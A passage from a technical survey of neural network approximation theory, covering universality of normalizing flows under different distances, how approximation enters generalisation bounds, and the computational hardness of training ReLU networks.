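sends the unit square to the triangle 0 < x₂ < x₁ < 1. Its determinant is 1/(2√z₁) × √z₁ = ½ everywhere, so uniform noise on the square, with density 1, becomes the uniform distribution on the triangle, with density 2.

For an affine coupling layer, the determinant is the exponential of the sum of the entries of s(a), so computing the density takes little computation. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of log p(x) over the data.

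### Three ways of being close

Distributions p₁, p₂, … converge in distribution to p if the average of every bounded continuous function under pₙ tends to its average under p. The total variation distance, a stricter measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, or half the integral of |p − q| if they have densities p and q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model q from the data distribution p is ∫ p log(p/q), and training minimises this divergence plus a constant.

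By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance. Convergence in total variation, in turn, implies convergence in distribution. Neither converse holds. If p is uniform on [0,1] and q is uniform on [0,0.99], their total variation distance is only 0.01, but the KL divergence of p from q is infinite because the interval (0.99,1] has positive probability under p and zero probability under q.

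Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Constructive conditional normalizing flows*, give an example that separates convergence in distribution from total variation. One version of it is the map

g(z) = z + sin(2πNz)/(10N)

on [0,1], applied to uniform noise. It moves no point by more than 1/(10N), so the output converges in distribution to the uniform distribution as N grows. But for every N, the slope of g swings between about 0.37 and 1.63. The points where the slope is below 1 make up half of the interval, and g squeezes them into a set of length 0.3. That set has probability 0.5 under the output distribution and 0.3 under the uniform one, so the total variation distance stays at 0.2. Even uniform approximation of a map, here the identity, does not give approximation in total variation.

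### From maps to distributions

A class of maps is distributionally universal if it can turn one fixed noise distribution into an approximation of any other distribution. The usual proofs rely on triangular maps, in which the k-th output depends only on the first k inputs and increases with the k-th. If the noise and the target both have densities, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement is a triangular map that carries one to the other. It sends z₁ to the value x₁ that has the same probability below it, then does the same for each later coordinate, conditional on the earlier ones. The map from the square to the triangle is an example.

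Suppose that a network g approximates a triangular map T in L^p on a compact set that contains nearly all the noise. The outputs g(z) and T(z) differ noticeably only on a set of small volume, which has small probability because the noise has a density. A bounded continuous function therefore has nearly the same average under both output distributions. Errors on that small set, however large, can change the average by at most twice the function's bound times the set's probability.

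Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that L^p-universality for smooth triangular maps implies distributional universality, meaning that the model's distributions can converge in distribution to any target. The target needn't have a density. It can be concentrated on one point, for example, because distributions with densities come arbitrarily close to it in this sense. Earlier proofs for neural autoregressive flows (2018) and sum-of-squares flows (2019) used sup-universality, which is a stronger condition than necessary. The L^p theorem settled the open question of whether affine coupling flows are distributionally universal. Its proof uses steep ramps that cause large errors, but these barely affect the output distribution because few noise samples fall on the ramps.

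A quantitative version uses the Wasserstein-p distance between two distributions, which is the smallest L^p average of the distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving each g(z) to T(z) is one way to do this, so the Wasserstein-p distance is at most the L^p error of the map, weighted by the noise distribution, as Álvarez-López, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Point interpolation and distributional universality in flow-based generative models*.

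The reverse implication fails because many maps carry one distribution to another. If z is standard normal, so is −z. The identity and the reflection therefore produce the same distribution, although their outputs differ by 2|z|. Smooth triangular maps, as a class, are distributionally universal but cannot approximate the swap (z₁, z₂) → (z₂, z₁), even in L². The first output of a triangular map depends only on z₁, so for uniform noise on [−1,1]² its mean squared error in approximating z₂ is at least 1/3.

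### What total variation requires

The oscillating map had accurate values but inaccurate slopes. To separate the two effects, let η be the map that applies g and then undoes T, so that η is the identity if g = T. Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet bound the total variation distance between the two output distributions by half of

Λ ∫ |η(z) − z| dz + M ∫ | |det Dη(z)| − 1 | dz,

where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the noise density and M its maximum. The first integral measures how far η moves points, and it is small if g is close to T on average and T⁻¹ is Lipschitz. The second measures how much η changes volumes, which depends on derivatives. It vanishes if g and T both preserve volume.

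Ishikawa and colleagues prove that invertible networks are universal in total variation, for targets with a density, if they approximate smooth triangular maps uniformly and the maps' first derivatives in L^1. Sum-of-squares flows satisfy this condition. For affine couplings, the L^p theorem gives only convergence in distribution. The argument that affine couplings are sup-universal replaces a flow with many short rounds of simpler flows. Álvarez-López and colleagues prove that the first derivatives of such rounds also converge, for continuously differentiable fields with a finite Lipschitz constant. If the sup-universality argument is right and this result extends to the polynomial fields it uses, affine couplings are also universal in total variation.

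Some applications need both the right map and the right distribution. For example, to sample an unknown quantity given a measurement, one can use a triangular map that produces the measurement first and then the unknown quantity. Another map that produces the same joint distribution may lack this structure. Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet prove that neural ODEs can simultaneously approximate any continuously differentiable diffeomorphism in L^p and its output distribution in total variation. The vector field is a single ReLU neuron, w max(0, a·x + b), whose weights change only finitely many times.

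The proof replaces the target map with a piecewise linear one and factors that into a volume-preserving map, a map that stretches or compresses a single coordinate, and another volume-preserving map. The neural ODE reproduces the middle map exactly and approximates the other two by swapping small cubes. Because these swaps preserve volume, moving points close to their targets is enough for approximation in total variation.

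Approximating an arbitrary map in d dimensions to error ε takes at least order ε^(−d) changes of weights. If the map is smooth enough, order ε^(−2) changes are sufficient, by a random sampling argument like Barron's. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is 100 changes instead of 10^10, ignoring constants. But the constant in the ε^(−2) bound grows exponentially with a measure of how hard the map is to reach from the identity.

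### Universality from nearly singular layers

Convergence in distribution is such a weak requirement that, in the plane, two affine coupling layers are enough. Represent the target by N equally likely points (uᵢ, vᵢ) with different first coordinates, and divide the line into N intervals that are equally likely under a standard normal distribution. Then, for a small δ > 0:

1. Replace z₁ with x₁ = t(z₂) + δz₁, where t equals uᵢ on most of the i-th interval and changes steeply between intervals.
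2. Replace z₂ with x₂ = m(x₁) + δz₂, where m is continuous and m(uᵢ) = vᵢ.

The output is then almost always close to one of the N points, each with probability about 1/N. But with δ = 0.001, the flow shrinks areas by a factor of a million, t is close to a discontinuous step function, and inverting the flow greatly magnifies rounding errors.

Frederic Koehler, Viraj Mehta and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that three coupling layers can approximate any distribution in Wasserstein distance. They noted that both their construction and the earlier L^p one need shifts that approximate step functions. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, add that the three-layer flow has a volume factor far below ε^(3D/2) for accuracy ε in D dimensions, where ε^(3D/2) is 10^(−30) for ε = 0.01 and D = 10.

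They also observe that this factor is the same at every input. They call any flow with a constant determinant volume-preserving, and prove that such flows are not universal in KL divergence, whatever their architecture. When the noise is Gaussian, the model's density at x is the Gaussian density at z divided by a constant c. In the plane, the region where the model's density exceeds a given level is therefore the image of a disc, and the region's area depends only on c and the level.

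The counterexample is a target that has density 0.9 on a unit square and falls off outside it. For every c, the model's density exceeds 0.8 on an area of at most 1/(0.8e), about 0.46, so it is too low by at least 0.1 on at least 0.54 of the square. The total variation distance is then at least 0.054 and, by Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 0.0058. Using the level 0.575 instead of 0.8 raises the bound on total variation to about 0.12. A smooth flow of this kind also preserves the number of density peaks, so it cannot turn Gaussian noise into a distribution with two peaks.

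The two-layer flow in the plane also has a constant determinant, δ². Flows with a constant determinant can therefore be universal for convergence in distribution but not in total variation. The two-layer flow concentrates its probability in tiny spots of very high density, much as a printer produces grey from dots of black ink. The average of a continuous function is nearly the same for fine dots as for even grey, but the densities are very different.

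### Building a flow one layer at a time

To avoid nearly singular layers, Draxler and colleagues require that each layer stretch or shrink distances by at most a fixed factor L > 1. They work in the opposite direction, from the data towards Gaussian noise, and add one layer at a time. Each layer rotates the data and splits the coordinates into two halves, a and b. It then moves the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of a, given b, towards 0 and 1. If they were m(b) and σ(b) before, correcting them completely reduces the KL divergence by half the average over b of

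m(b)² + σ(b)² − 1 − log σ(b)²,

summed over the coordinates of a. Since the KL divergence cannot become negative, the gains from successive layers must tend to zero.

If no rotation allows any gain, the distribution is already the standard normal. Conditional means of zero in every rotation imply that it is rotationally symmetric, and the only such distribution with conditional variances of 1 is the standard normal. For example, the uniform distribution on a disc centred at the origin has conditional means of zero, but its conditional variance depends on b because the chords of a disc are longest in the middle, so another layer can improve it.

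This is weaker than universality in KL divergence. Gains that tend to zero do not by themselves imply that the remaining divergence also tends to zero. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that it does, and the divergence decreased during training in their experiment on a two-dimensional toy distribution. Their proof gives no bound on the number of layers, and well-conditioned layers can compose into a badly conditioned flow. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor of L = 2, fifty layers can stretch them by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15.

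It is also unclear how many layers a practical flow needs when it is built from autoregressive blocks, which scale and shift each coordinate by amounts computed from all the preceding ones. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such blocks in an image generator with 3.8 billion parameters, reversing the order of the coordinates from one block to the next. They state that three blocks are universal for continuous densities but that two are not. According to their proof sketch, two blocks let each coordinate except the last follow an infinite mixture of Gaussians given the preceding ones, but the last follows only a single Gaussian.

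The sketch overlooks that the earlier outputs also depend on the noise in the last coordinate. In the plane, suppose the first block replaces z₁ with x₁ = |z₂| + 0.001z₁, and the second replaces z₂ with x₂ = z₂/x₁ unless x₁ is close to zero or negative. Given x₁ = 1, x₂ is then close to 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its conditional distribution is not a single Gaussian. The two coupling layers that concentrate probability near N points are also a pair of such blocks, so two blocks are enough for convergence in distribution in the plane. The sketch does not establish how many blocks are needed for convergence in total variation. Gu and colleagues consider the supposed limitation negligible for images, and put most of their network's layers into one deep block followed by a few shallow ones.

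### Bounded Lipschitz constants

A fixed bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole flow limits what it can approximate. Let the target be uniform on the two intervals [−2,−1] and [1,2], and let g be an increasing map with Lipschitz constant L, applied to standard normal noise. The noise values that g maps into the gap between −1 and 1 form an interval of length at least 2/L. The flow therefore puts probability in the gap, where the target has none, and if the interval does not contain 0, it also divides the rest unevenly between the two sides. Either way, the total variation distance is at least Φ(2/L) − ½, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 0.079 for L = 10 and 0.008 for L = 100.

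Schönlieb and Iske (2026) show in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that such limits come from fixing the Lipschitz bound in advance. For every target density and every ε > 0, they construct a map g that turns Gaussian noise into a density within ε of the target in L^1, where g and its inverse are both Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constants may grow as ε shrinks.

The construction comes from diffusion models. It first replaces the target with a distribution on a bounded region, blurred by a little Gaussian noise, which changes the density only slightly in L^1. It then gradually shrinks the data and adds more noise until the distribution is nearly standard normal. If p_t is the density at time t, the differential equation

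dx/dt = −½(x + ∇ log p_t(x))

carries points through the same sequence of distributions without any randomness. The initial blurring ensures that the right-hand side has a finite Lipschitz constant over any finite time, and therefore so do the resulting map and its inverse. Running the equation backwards turns Gaussian noise into an approximation of the target. For the blurred distributions themselves, the approximation also converges in KL divergence. The theorem concerns maps in general, so a particular architecture still has to approximate them and their derivatives.

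### Matching points and matching distributions

A flow that sends sample points exactly to their targets may still produce the wrong distribution. Álvarez-López and colleagues study neural ODEs with vector fields w max(0, a·x + b) in which w is perpendicular to a. In two or more dimensions, these flows can send any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, but they preserve volume. Starting from the uniform distribution on the unit square, they therefore cannot produce the uniform distribution on its left half. The output has density 1 wherever its density is nonzero, so it puts at most half of its probability in the left half, and its total variation distance from the target is at least ½.

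In their experiment with this target, flows matched 64 and then 256 sample points accurately, while the errors in total variation and Wasserstein distance stayed well above zero. Flows can keep matching more points without approximating the distribution only if their Lipschitz constants grow without limit. Álvarez-López and colleagues prove that point matching and Wasserstein approximation are equivalent when the required Lipschitz constant has a bound that does not depend on the number of points or the accuracy.

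If every vector field in a family is zero at the origin, no flow in that family can move the origin. Some of these families can still approximate, in total variation, every target distribution that has a density, because the origin has probability zero when the noise has a density.

Earlier work had proved distributional universality for particular neural ODEs in Wasserstein distance, total variation and KL divergence. Álvarez-López and colleagues give general conditions for universality in total variation, which cover vector fields of the form Wσ(Ax + b) whose weights change finitely many times. The activation σ can be the ReLU or any non-affine function with a bounded, continuous derivative, and the noise and the target can have any densities.

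In the plane, their proof first matches the distribution of one coordinate. It then rearranges the other much as the slicing construction for affine couplings does, using shears to stagger the slices and put them back. The steep ramps between slices add little error in total variation, because a shear preserves area however steep it is and little probability falls on the ramps.

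## What approximation theorems contribute to generalisation bounds, 1989 to 2026

The theorems so far concern the best network in a class, chosen with full knowledge of the target. A training algorithm has only a finite number of examples, usually noisy, and must produce a network that also predicts well on new inputs. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on that network's error, and an approximation theorem can supply part of the bound.

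Suppose the N training examples are independent draws of an input X and a label Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise averages zero at every input. Let R(g) be the expected squared error of a network g on a new example, and R_N(g) its mean squared error on the training examples. Within a given class, let g* be the network with the smallest R, ĝ the one with the smallest R_N, and g̃ the one that training actually returns. Then

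R(g̃) − R(f) = [R(g*) − R(f)] + [R(ĝ) − R(g*)] + [R(g̃) − R(ĝ)].

The three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, and Petersen and Zech organise their textbook around them. R(f) is the variance of the noise, which no predictor can avoid. A universality theorem shows that the approximation error becomes small if the class is large enough, but it does not bound the other two errors.

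The last bracket can even be negative, because a network that fits the training data less closely than ĝ may predict better. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* instead measures the optimisation error on the training data, as R_N(g̃) − R_N(ĝ), which cannot be negative. With this definition,

R(g̃) − R(g*) ≤ R_N(g̃) − R_N(ĝ) + 2 × the largest gap |R(g) − R_N(g)| in the class.

Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error but can only increase the largest gap.

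### Universal classes can fit any labels

If a class is sup-universal, the largest gap between training error and expected error does not shrink as the number N of training examples grows. When N distinct inputs are each labelled 1 or −1 by a coin toss, some continuous function fits all the labels, and some network in the class is uniformly close to that function, so the network's training error is nearly zero. On new examples with random labels, every network has an expected squared error of at least 1, so the largest gap is at least about 1 for every N.

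An L^p-universal class has the same problem when the inputs have a density, because with probability one its networks can match any labels on a finite sample as closely as desired. Polynomials with rational coefficients can match the labels this closely, and for each such polynomial, some sequence of networks converges to it at almost every input. There are only countably many of these polynomials, so the exceptional inputs together have probability zero.

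Limiting the number of weights does not necessarily prevent a network from fitting random labels. The network of Maiorov and Pinkus with 903 neurons in its first hidden layer and 43 in its second is universal for ten inputs, so it can fit random labels on a billion points.

Universality also does not determine how a fitted network behaves between the training points. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and every label is 0. A ReLU network that always outputs 0 fits these data perfectly, and so does sin(10πx), a network with a single sine neuron. One-hidden-layer networks are universal with either activation, yet these two functions agree at the eleven data points and differ everywhere else on [0,1]. If one of them is the target, the other has a mean squared error of 1/2 over [0,1]. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the target or a bias built into the learning method.

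### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks in practical use can fit random labels too. They trained standard image classifiers twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on random ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. These are the results without explicit regularisation:

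| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers of 512, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

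For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training settings and N, and holds for all data, must be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels.

Explicit regularisation did not explain the difference either. Random cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

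Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2N + d weights can fit any labels on N points in d dimensions. The proof projects the points onto a line, as Hornik and colleagues did for finitely many points, but uses ReLU neurons instead of steps. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colour channels, this takes 102,352 weights, compared with 1,649,402 in the small Inception network.

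Zhang and colleagues pointed to the training algorithm as a partial explanation. In linear regression with more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly, and stochastic gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. But the norm alone does not predict accuracy. In their experiment with handwritten digits, applying a wavelet transform to the images reduced the test error of the minimum-norm fit from 1.2% to 0.6%, although it raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

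Since then, researchers have shifted their attention from the size of the class to which of its members training selects. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the experiment as ruling out the classical explanation that the effective class is simple. For linear regression, theorems now give conditions on the data covariance under which the minimum-norm fit predicts almost optimally despite matching noisy labels exactly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this benign overfitting and describes the underlying preference for some functions over others as a prior. Zhao discusses bounds that use this kind of additional information, such as weight norms, the margin by which a classifier is right, or a prior over networks.

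No comparable theorem covers deep networks in general. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) lists several candidate explanations, including the geometry of the loss function and small subnetworks that already suit the task. Whether gradient descent is essential is also unsettled. The subtitle of *Deep lifts* (2026) states that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

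### Barron's trade-off

Universality guarantees that a large enough class of networks has an approximation error below any given tolerance. If that class has limited complexity, enough data makes its estimation error small too. Halbert White used this idea in 1990 to prove that the total error tends to zero if the network grows slowly enough with the sample. The argument gives no rate, because a density theorem allows the approximation error to fall arbitrarily slowly.

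Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, obtained a rate from the 1993 theorem, which bounds the squared approximation error of n sigmoid neurons by a multiple of C²/n. C measures high-frequency content as in that theorem, except that the 1994 paper measures the size of a frequency by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates instead of by its length.

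To bound the estimation error, Barron rounds the weights to a fine grid, which leaves finitely many networks. Suppose one of them, g, has a mean squared distance r from f. On a single example, g's squared error exceeds f's by r on average, with a variance of at most a constant times r if the labels and outputs are bounded. The chance that g fits N examples better than f is therefore at most e^(−kNr) for some constant k. With M candidate networks, it is unlikely that any with r well above (log M)/(kN) fits the examples better than f. Choosing among M networks therefore adds an error of order (log M)/N.

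A network with n neurons has n(d + 2) + 1 weights and biases, so log M is of order nd log N. Steep sigmoids need large weights and thus more grid points, but this affects only the logarithm. In total, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

With C = 1, d = 10 and a million examples, the terms are as follows, leaving out the constant:

| Neurons n | Approximation | Estimation | Sum |
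|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.101 |
| 85 | 0.0118 | 0.0117 | 0.0235 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The largest network has the best approximation guarantee but also the largest total error bound. The total is smallest at n = C√(N/(d log N)), where the two terms are equal and their sum is of order C√((d/N) log N). Halving this bound takes slightly more than four times as much data. If we know only that a target of ten variables has one bounded derivative, the best possible rate is N^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

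Barron shows that the same rate holds when C is unknown if one adds a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe each network. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best fit, so the optimisation error is zero. Its network sizes are also far smaller than those in the random-label experiment. For a million examples it gives 85 neurons with 1,021 weights and biases, about one per thousand examples, whereas the small Inception network has 33 weights per training image.

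### Compositions of simple functions

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a bound for deep networks in which all three errors appear. The networks have L hidden layers and at most W nonzero weights and biases, all between −1 and 1. Let A be the squared sup-norm error of the best such network, and Δ the expected value of R_N(g̃) − R_N(ĝ). If W and d are at most N, the expected squared error of the trained network, not counting the noise, is at most

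4A + 4Δ + K × WL(log N)/N,

where K depends only on a bound on the target and the outputs. There is also a lower bound. If Δ is much larger than the last term, the prediction error is at least a constant fraction of Δ, so poor training cannot turn out to be harmless.

The targets are compositions of functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, suppose a function of 64 variables combines them in pairs, combines the 32 results in pairs, and continues until one number remains. If each of the 63 two-variable functions has two bounded derivatives, networks with W weights can approximate the full function with a squared error of about W^(−2), ignoring logarithms. The estimation error with N samples is about W/N. The two errors are equal at W = N^(1/3), which gives a total error of about N^(−2/3).

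Without the pairwise structure, a function of 64 variables with two derivatives has a squared approximation error of about W^(−1/16), and the same calculation gives a rate of N^(−1/17). Halving the error takes 131,072 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times for the structured target. The structured target needs less data only because its approximation rate is better.

Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no other method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Wavelet expansions are also dense in L², but wavelet estimators converge much more slowly for some compositions. If the target is h(x₁ + … + x_d) and h has Lipschitz constant 1, networks reach the rate N^(−2/3), while wavelet estimators cannot do better than N^(−2/(2 + d)).

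A faster approximation rate does not always improve the total error bound. For targets with s derivatives on d-dimensional inputs, very deep ReLU networks with W weights reach a squared error of W^(−4s/d) instead of W^(−2s/d) by storing more information in each weight. Their VC dimension then grows like W² instead of W, and so does the estimation error. With N samples, balancing W^(−4s/d) against W²/N gives N^(−2s/(2s + d)), the same as balancing W^(−2s/d) against W/N. Schmidt-Hieber uses this link between approximation and estimation to prove lower bounds on network size, because if much smaller networks could approximate the targets equally well, their total error would fall faster with N than any method can achieve.

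### Why an average error is enough

For any network g, the expected squared error on a new example is

R(g) = noise variance + the average of (g(X) − f(X))² over the inputs.

Apart from a constant, R(g) is the square of the L² error under the input distribution, and least-squares training minimises a sample version of it. The best network in the class affects the bound only through its value of R. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem uses the sup norm for A, but the lemma used to prove it requires only the average squared error.

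L^p approximation under the input distribution is enough to control the L² error. For p ≥ 2, the L² error is at most the L^p error. For p below 2, if the target and the network's outputs lie in an interval of length b, then the pointwise error e satisfies |e|² ≤ b^(2−p)|e|^p. An L^p theorem for Lebesgue measure also applies if the input distribution has a bounded density.

This makes the constructions with thin strips or steep ramps usable in generalisation bounds. But the guarantee also covers only average error. A narrow tent of height 1 hardly affects that average, although the network may be wrong by 1 at the peak. Ruling out such errors takes more data, and another input distribution might concentrate on the tent.

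### Approximating networks with bounded slope

A class of networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant L cannot fit arbitrary labels. For example, fitting the labels 1 and −1 at two inputs 0.001 apart requires L to be at least 2,000. Such a class can be universal only for targets that satisfy the same Lipschitz bound, and Hong and Kratsios (2024) proved in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* that it is universal for those targets.

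In their theorem, a function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in output to the sum of the absolute changes in the input coordinates. For every target on [0,1]^d with Lipschitz constant L and every positive whole number m, there is a ReLU network with Lipschitz constant at most L, sup-norm error at most Ld/(2m), and at most 16d(m + 1)^d nonzero weights and biases. In constructions with steep ramps, by contrast, the network's Lipschitz constant can grow without limit as the error shrinks.

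With one input, the new network joins the target's values at m + 1 equally spaced points by straight lines, whose slopes never exceed the target's Lipschitz constant L in absolute value. With more inputs, Hong and Kratsios cut each grid cube into simplices whose corners can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one coordinate. Each partial derivative of the linear interpolation is then a difference quotient of the target along an edge, so its absolute value is at most L. They prove that, apart from reflections, no other way of cutting the cube preserves the Lipschitz constant for every target.

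Their generalisation bound is less favourable than the abstract's rate of (log N)/√N suggests. It takes the smaller of two terms. One falls at nearly that rate but grows rapidly with width and, for wide networks, with depth, so it applies to networks of fixed size. The other does not depend on the network's size and is of order

L^(d/(d+3)) × N^(−1/(d+3)).

With ten inputs, halving this term takes 8,192 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the inputs have mean zero and covariance I/N, where I is the identity matrix, so with a million examples in ten dimensions, a typical input is only about 0.003 from the origin. For inputs spread over the whole cube, a standard covering argument still gives a gap of order L × N^(−1/d) when d is at least 3. Bounding the slope makes universality compatible with generalisation, but the curse of dimensionality remains because the class of all Lipschitz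 functions is so large.

### From the best network to the trained one

Recent work tries to bound all three errors for networks trained by gradient descent. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) does this for deep networks with more weights than examples. Its analysis of training compares the network with its linear approximation around the current weights.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) divides the error into four parts. The first three measure the distance from the trained network to its linearisation at the starting weights, from that linearisation to a finite-width kernel method, and from that method to its infinite-width limit. The fourth is the error of the limiting kernel method. Approximation matters only in this fourth part, which depends on how well the limiting kernel method approximates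 the target. A theorem about the best network of a given size does not bound this approximation error, because that network's weights may be far from the starting weights.

*Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) studies networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model. It writes their risk as the sum of the smallest possible risk, an approximation error and a generalisation error. The sum has no term for optimisation error because the paper assumes an exact minimiser of the training loss, which practical training usually does not find.

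### The theorem in arguments about AI

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They report that their opponents use the universal approximation theorem to argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. This is correct for continuous functions on a compact set, and it refutes the claim that feedforward networks cannot represent such behaviour at all. But the same argument works for polynomials, and it does not show that a network of practical size would be enough or that training would find it.

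Landgrebe and Smith accept that representational capacity is not what limits neural networks. They object that the theorem only proves that an approximating network exists, that it covers fixed functions on compact sets, and that intelligent behaviour in a changing world may not be a stable function at all. The first objection is right, since the theorem does not bound the estimation or optimisation error. The last is weaker, because a changing world may only require more inputs. The correct answer to "What day is it?" changes daily, but it is a fixed function of the question and a calendar reading.

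The main argument for the impossibility claim is that the data a system receives in use will not follow the distribution of its training data. In that case, none of the generalisation bounds above applies. But a network can perform well without a guarantee, so the claim needs a separate argument that learning must fail.

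## Finding and running the promised network, 1988 to 2026

A universality theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but using the network also requires finding them in a reasonable time. For some problems, no algorithm can compute them from the available data, however long it runs. The theorems also assume exact real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every operation.

### Training as a search problem

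Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. They proved that deciding whether any weights make it reproduce a given list of labelled examples is NP-complete. If an algorithm could always decide this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem in the class NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no such algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

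In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) prove that for a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x), it is NP-hard to find the w with the smallest mean squared error on given examples, or even to get within a large factor of that error. They point out that some papers credit Blum and Rivest with the hardness of training ReLU networks, although it is unclear how to derive it from Blum and Rivest's theorem, which is about threshold units.

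In *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman derive the hardness of a single ReLU from the set cover problem, which asks whether some k sets from a given collection together contain every element. In outline, the neuron has one weight w_S for each set S and two extra weights, u and v. For a small ε > 0, the examples ask for these outputs:

- max(0, u) = 1 and max(0, v) = ε
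- max(0, v + w_S) = ε for each set S
- max(0, u + the sum of w_S over all sets S containing the element) = 0 for each element

Since u has to be close to 1, every element needs a set with a clearly negative weight. For that set, v + w_S is negative, so the neuron outputs 0 instead of ε, which adds ε² to the squared error. If ε is small enough, a total squared error of kε² is achievable exactly when k sets cover all the elements. *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives an independent proof that starts from the subset sum problem.

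This argument applies only to data that no single ReLU fits exactly. If one does fit, linear programming finds it, because a positive label y gives the equation w·x = y and a label of 0 gives the inequality w·x ≤ 0. Goel and colleagues prove that with two or more ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even if a perfect fit exists. For more general architectures, *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most researchers think this problem is harder than those in NP.

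These theorems concern the worst possible data, a number of inputs that grows with the problem, and a network of prescribed size. Dropping one of these conditions can make training easier. If the number of inputs is fixed, an algorithm by Raman Arora and co-authors finds the best weights in polynomial time. If the data and weights are bounded, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues gets within ε of the smallest error for a single ReLU in time that is polynomial in the size of the data but exponential in 1/ε². They show that this exponent is the best possible under a plausible hardness assumption. If the algorithm may output a function other than a single ReLU, an exponent of order 1/ε is enough.

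### Very wide networks

Adding neurons can make the fitting problem easy. Zhang and colleagues' construction fits any labels on N points with about N hidden neurons, and it requires only sorting the points and solving a system of linear equations.

Gradient descent also reaches zero training error if the network is wide enough. Let r be the list of errors on the N training examples. If gradient descent on half the sum of their squares takes very small steps, then

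dr/dt = −Hr,

where the entry of H for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those two examples with respect to the weights. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some λ > 0, the length of r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, for example, the errors fall by a factor of 1,000 by time 69. In a very wide network with random starting weights, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so H hardly changes and it is enough to bound λ at the start. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (2022) cites several convergence proofs for wide networks, including *Gradient descent provably optimizes over-parameterized neural networks*.

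These proofs do not conflict with the hardness results, which concern networks with far fewer neurons than training examples. The proofs bound only the error on the training data, and they apply only when the weights stay near their starting values. The network then behaves much like a kernel method, a weighted sum of fixed features.

### What gradient descent can learn

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* whether gradient descent can find the deep networks from depth separation theorems. One of their target functions is a two-valued version of Telgarsky's sawtooth, which alternates between 1 and −1 on stripes of width 2^(−n). The sign of a ReLU network with about n layers reproduces it.

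Why gradient descent fails is easiest to see with one input. Malach and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)g(x)), where f is the target and g the network. As long as g stays between −1 and 1, the derivative of the average loss with respect to a weight θ is minus the average of f × ∂g/∂θ. If ∂g/∂θ, as a function of x, has Lipschitz constant L, its values on neighbouring stripes differ by at most L × 2^(−n). Since f has opposite signs on those stripes, their contributions to the average almost cancel. The derivative of the loss is therefore at most L × 2^(−n−1) in size, or about 4 × 10^(−15) for L = 10 and n = 50. A million steps at learning rate 1 would move the weight by less than 10^(−8). Rescaling the gradient doesn't help in practice because rounding errors are much larger than the gradient itself.

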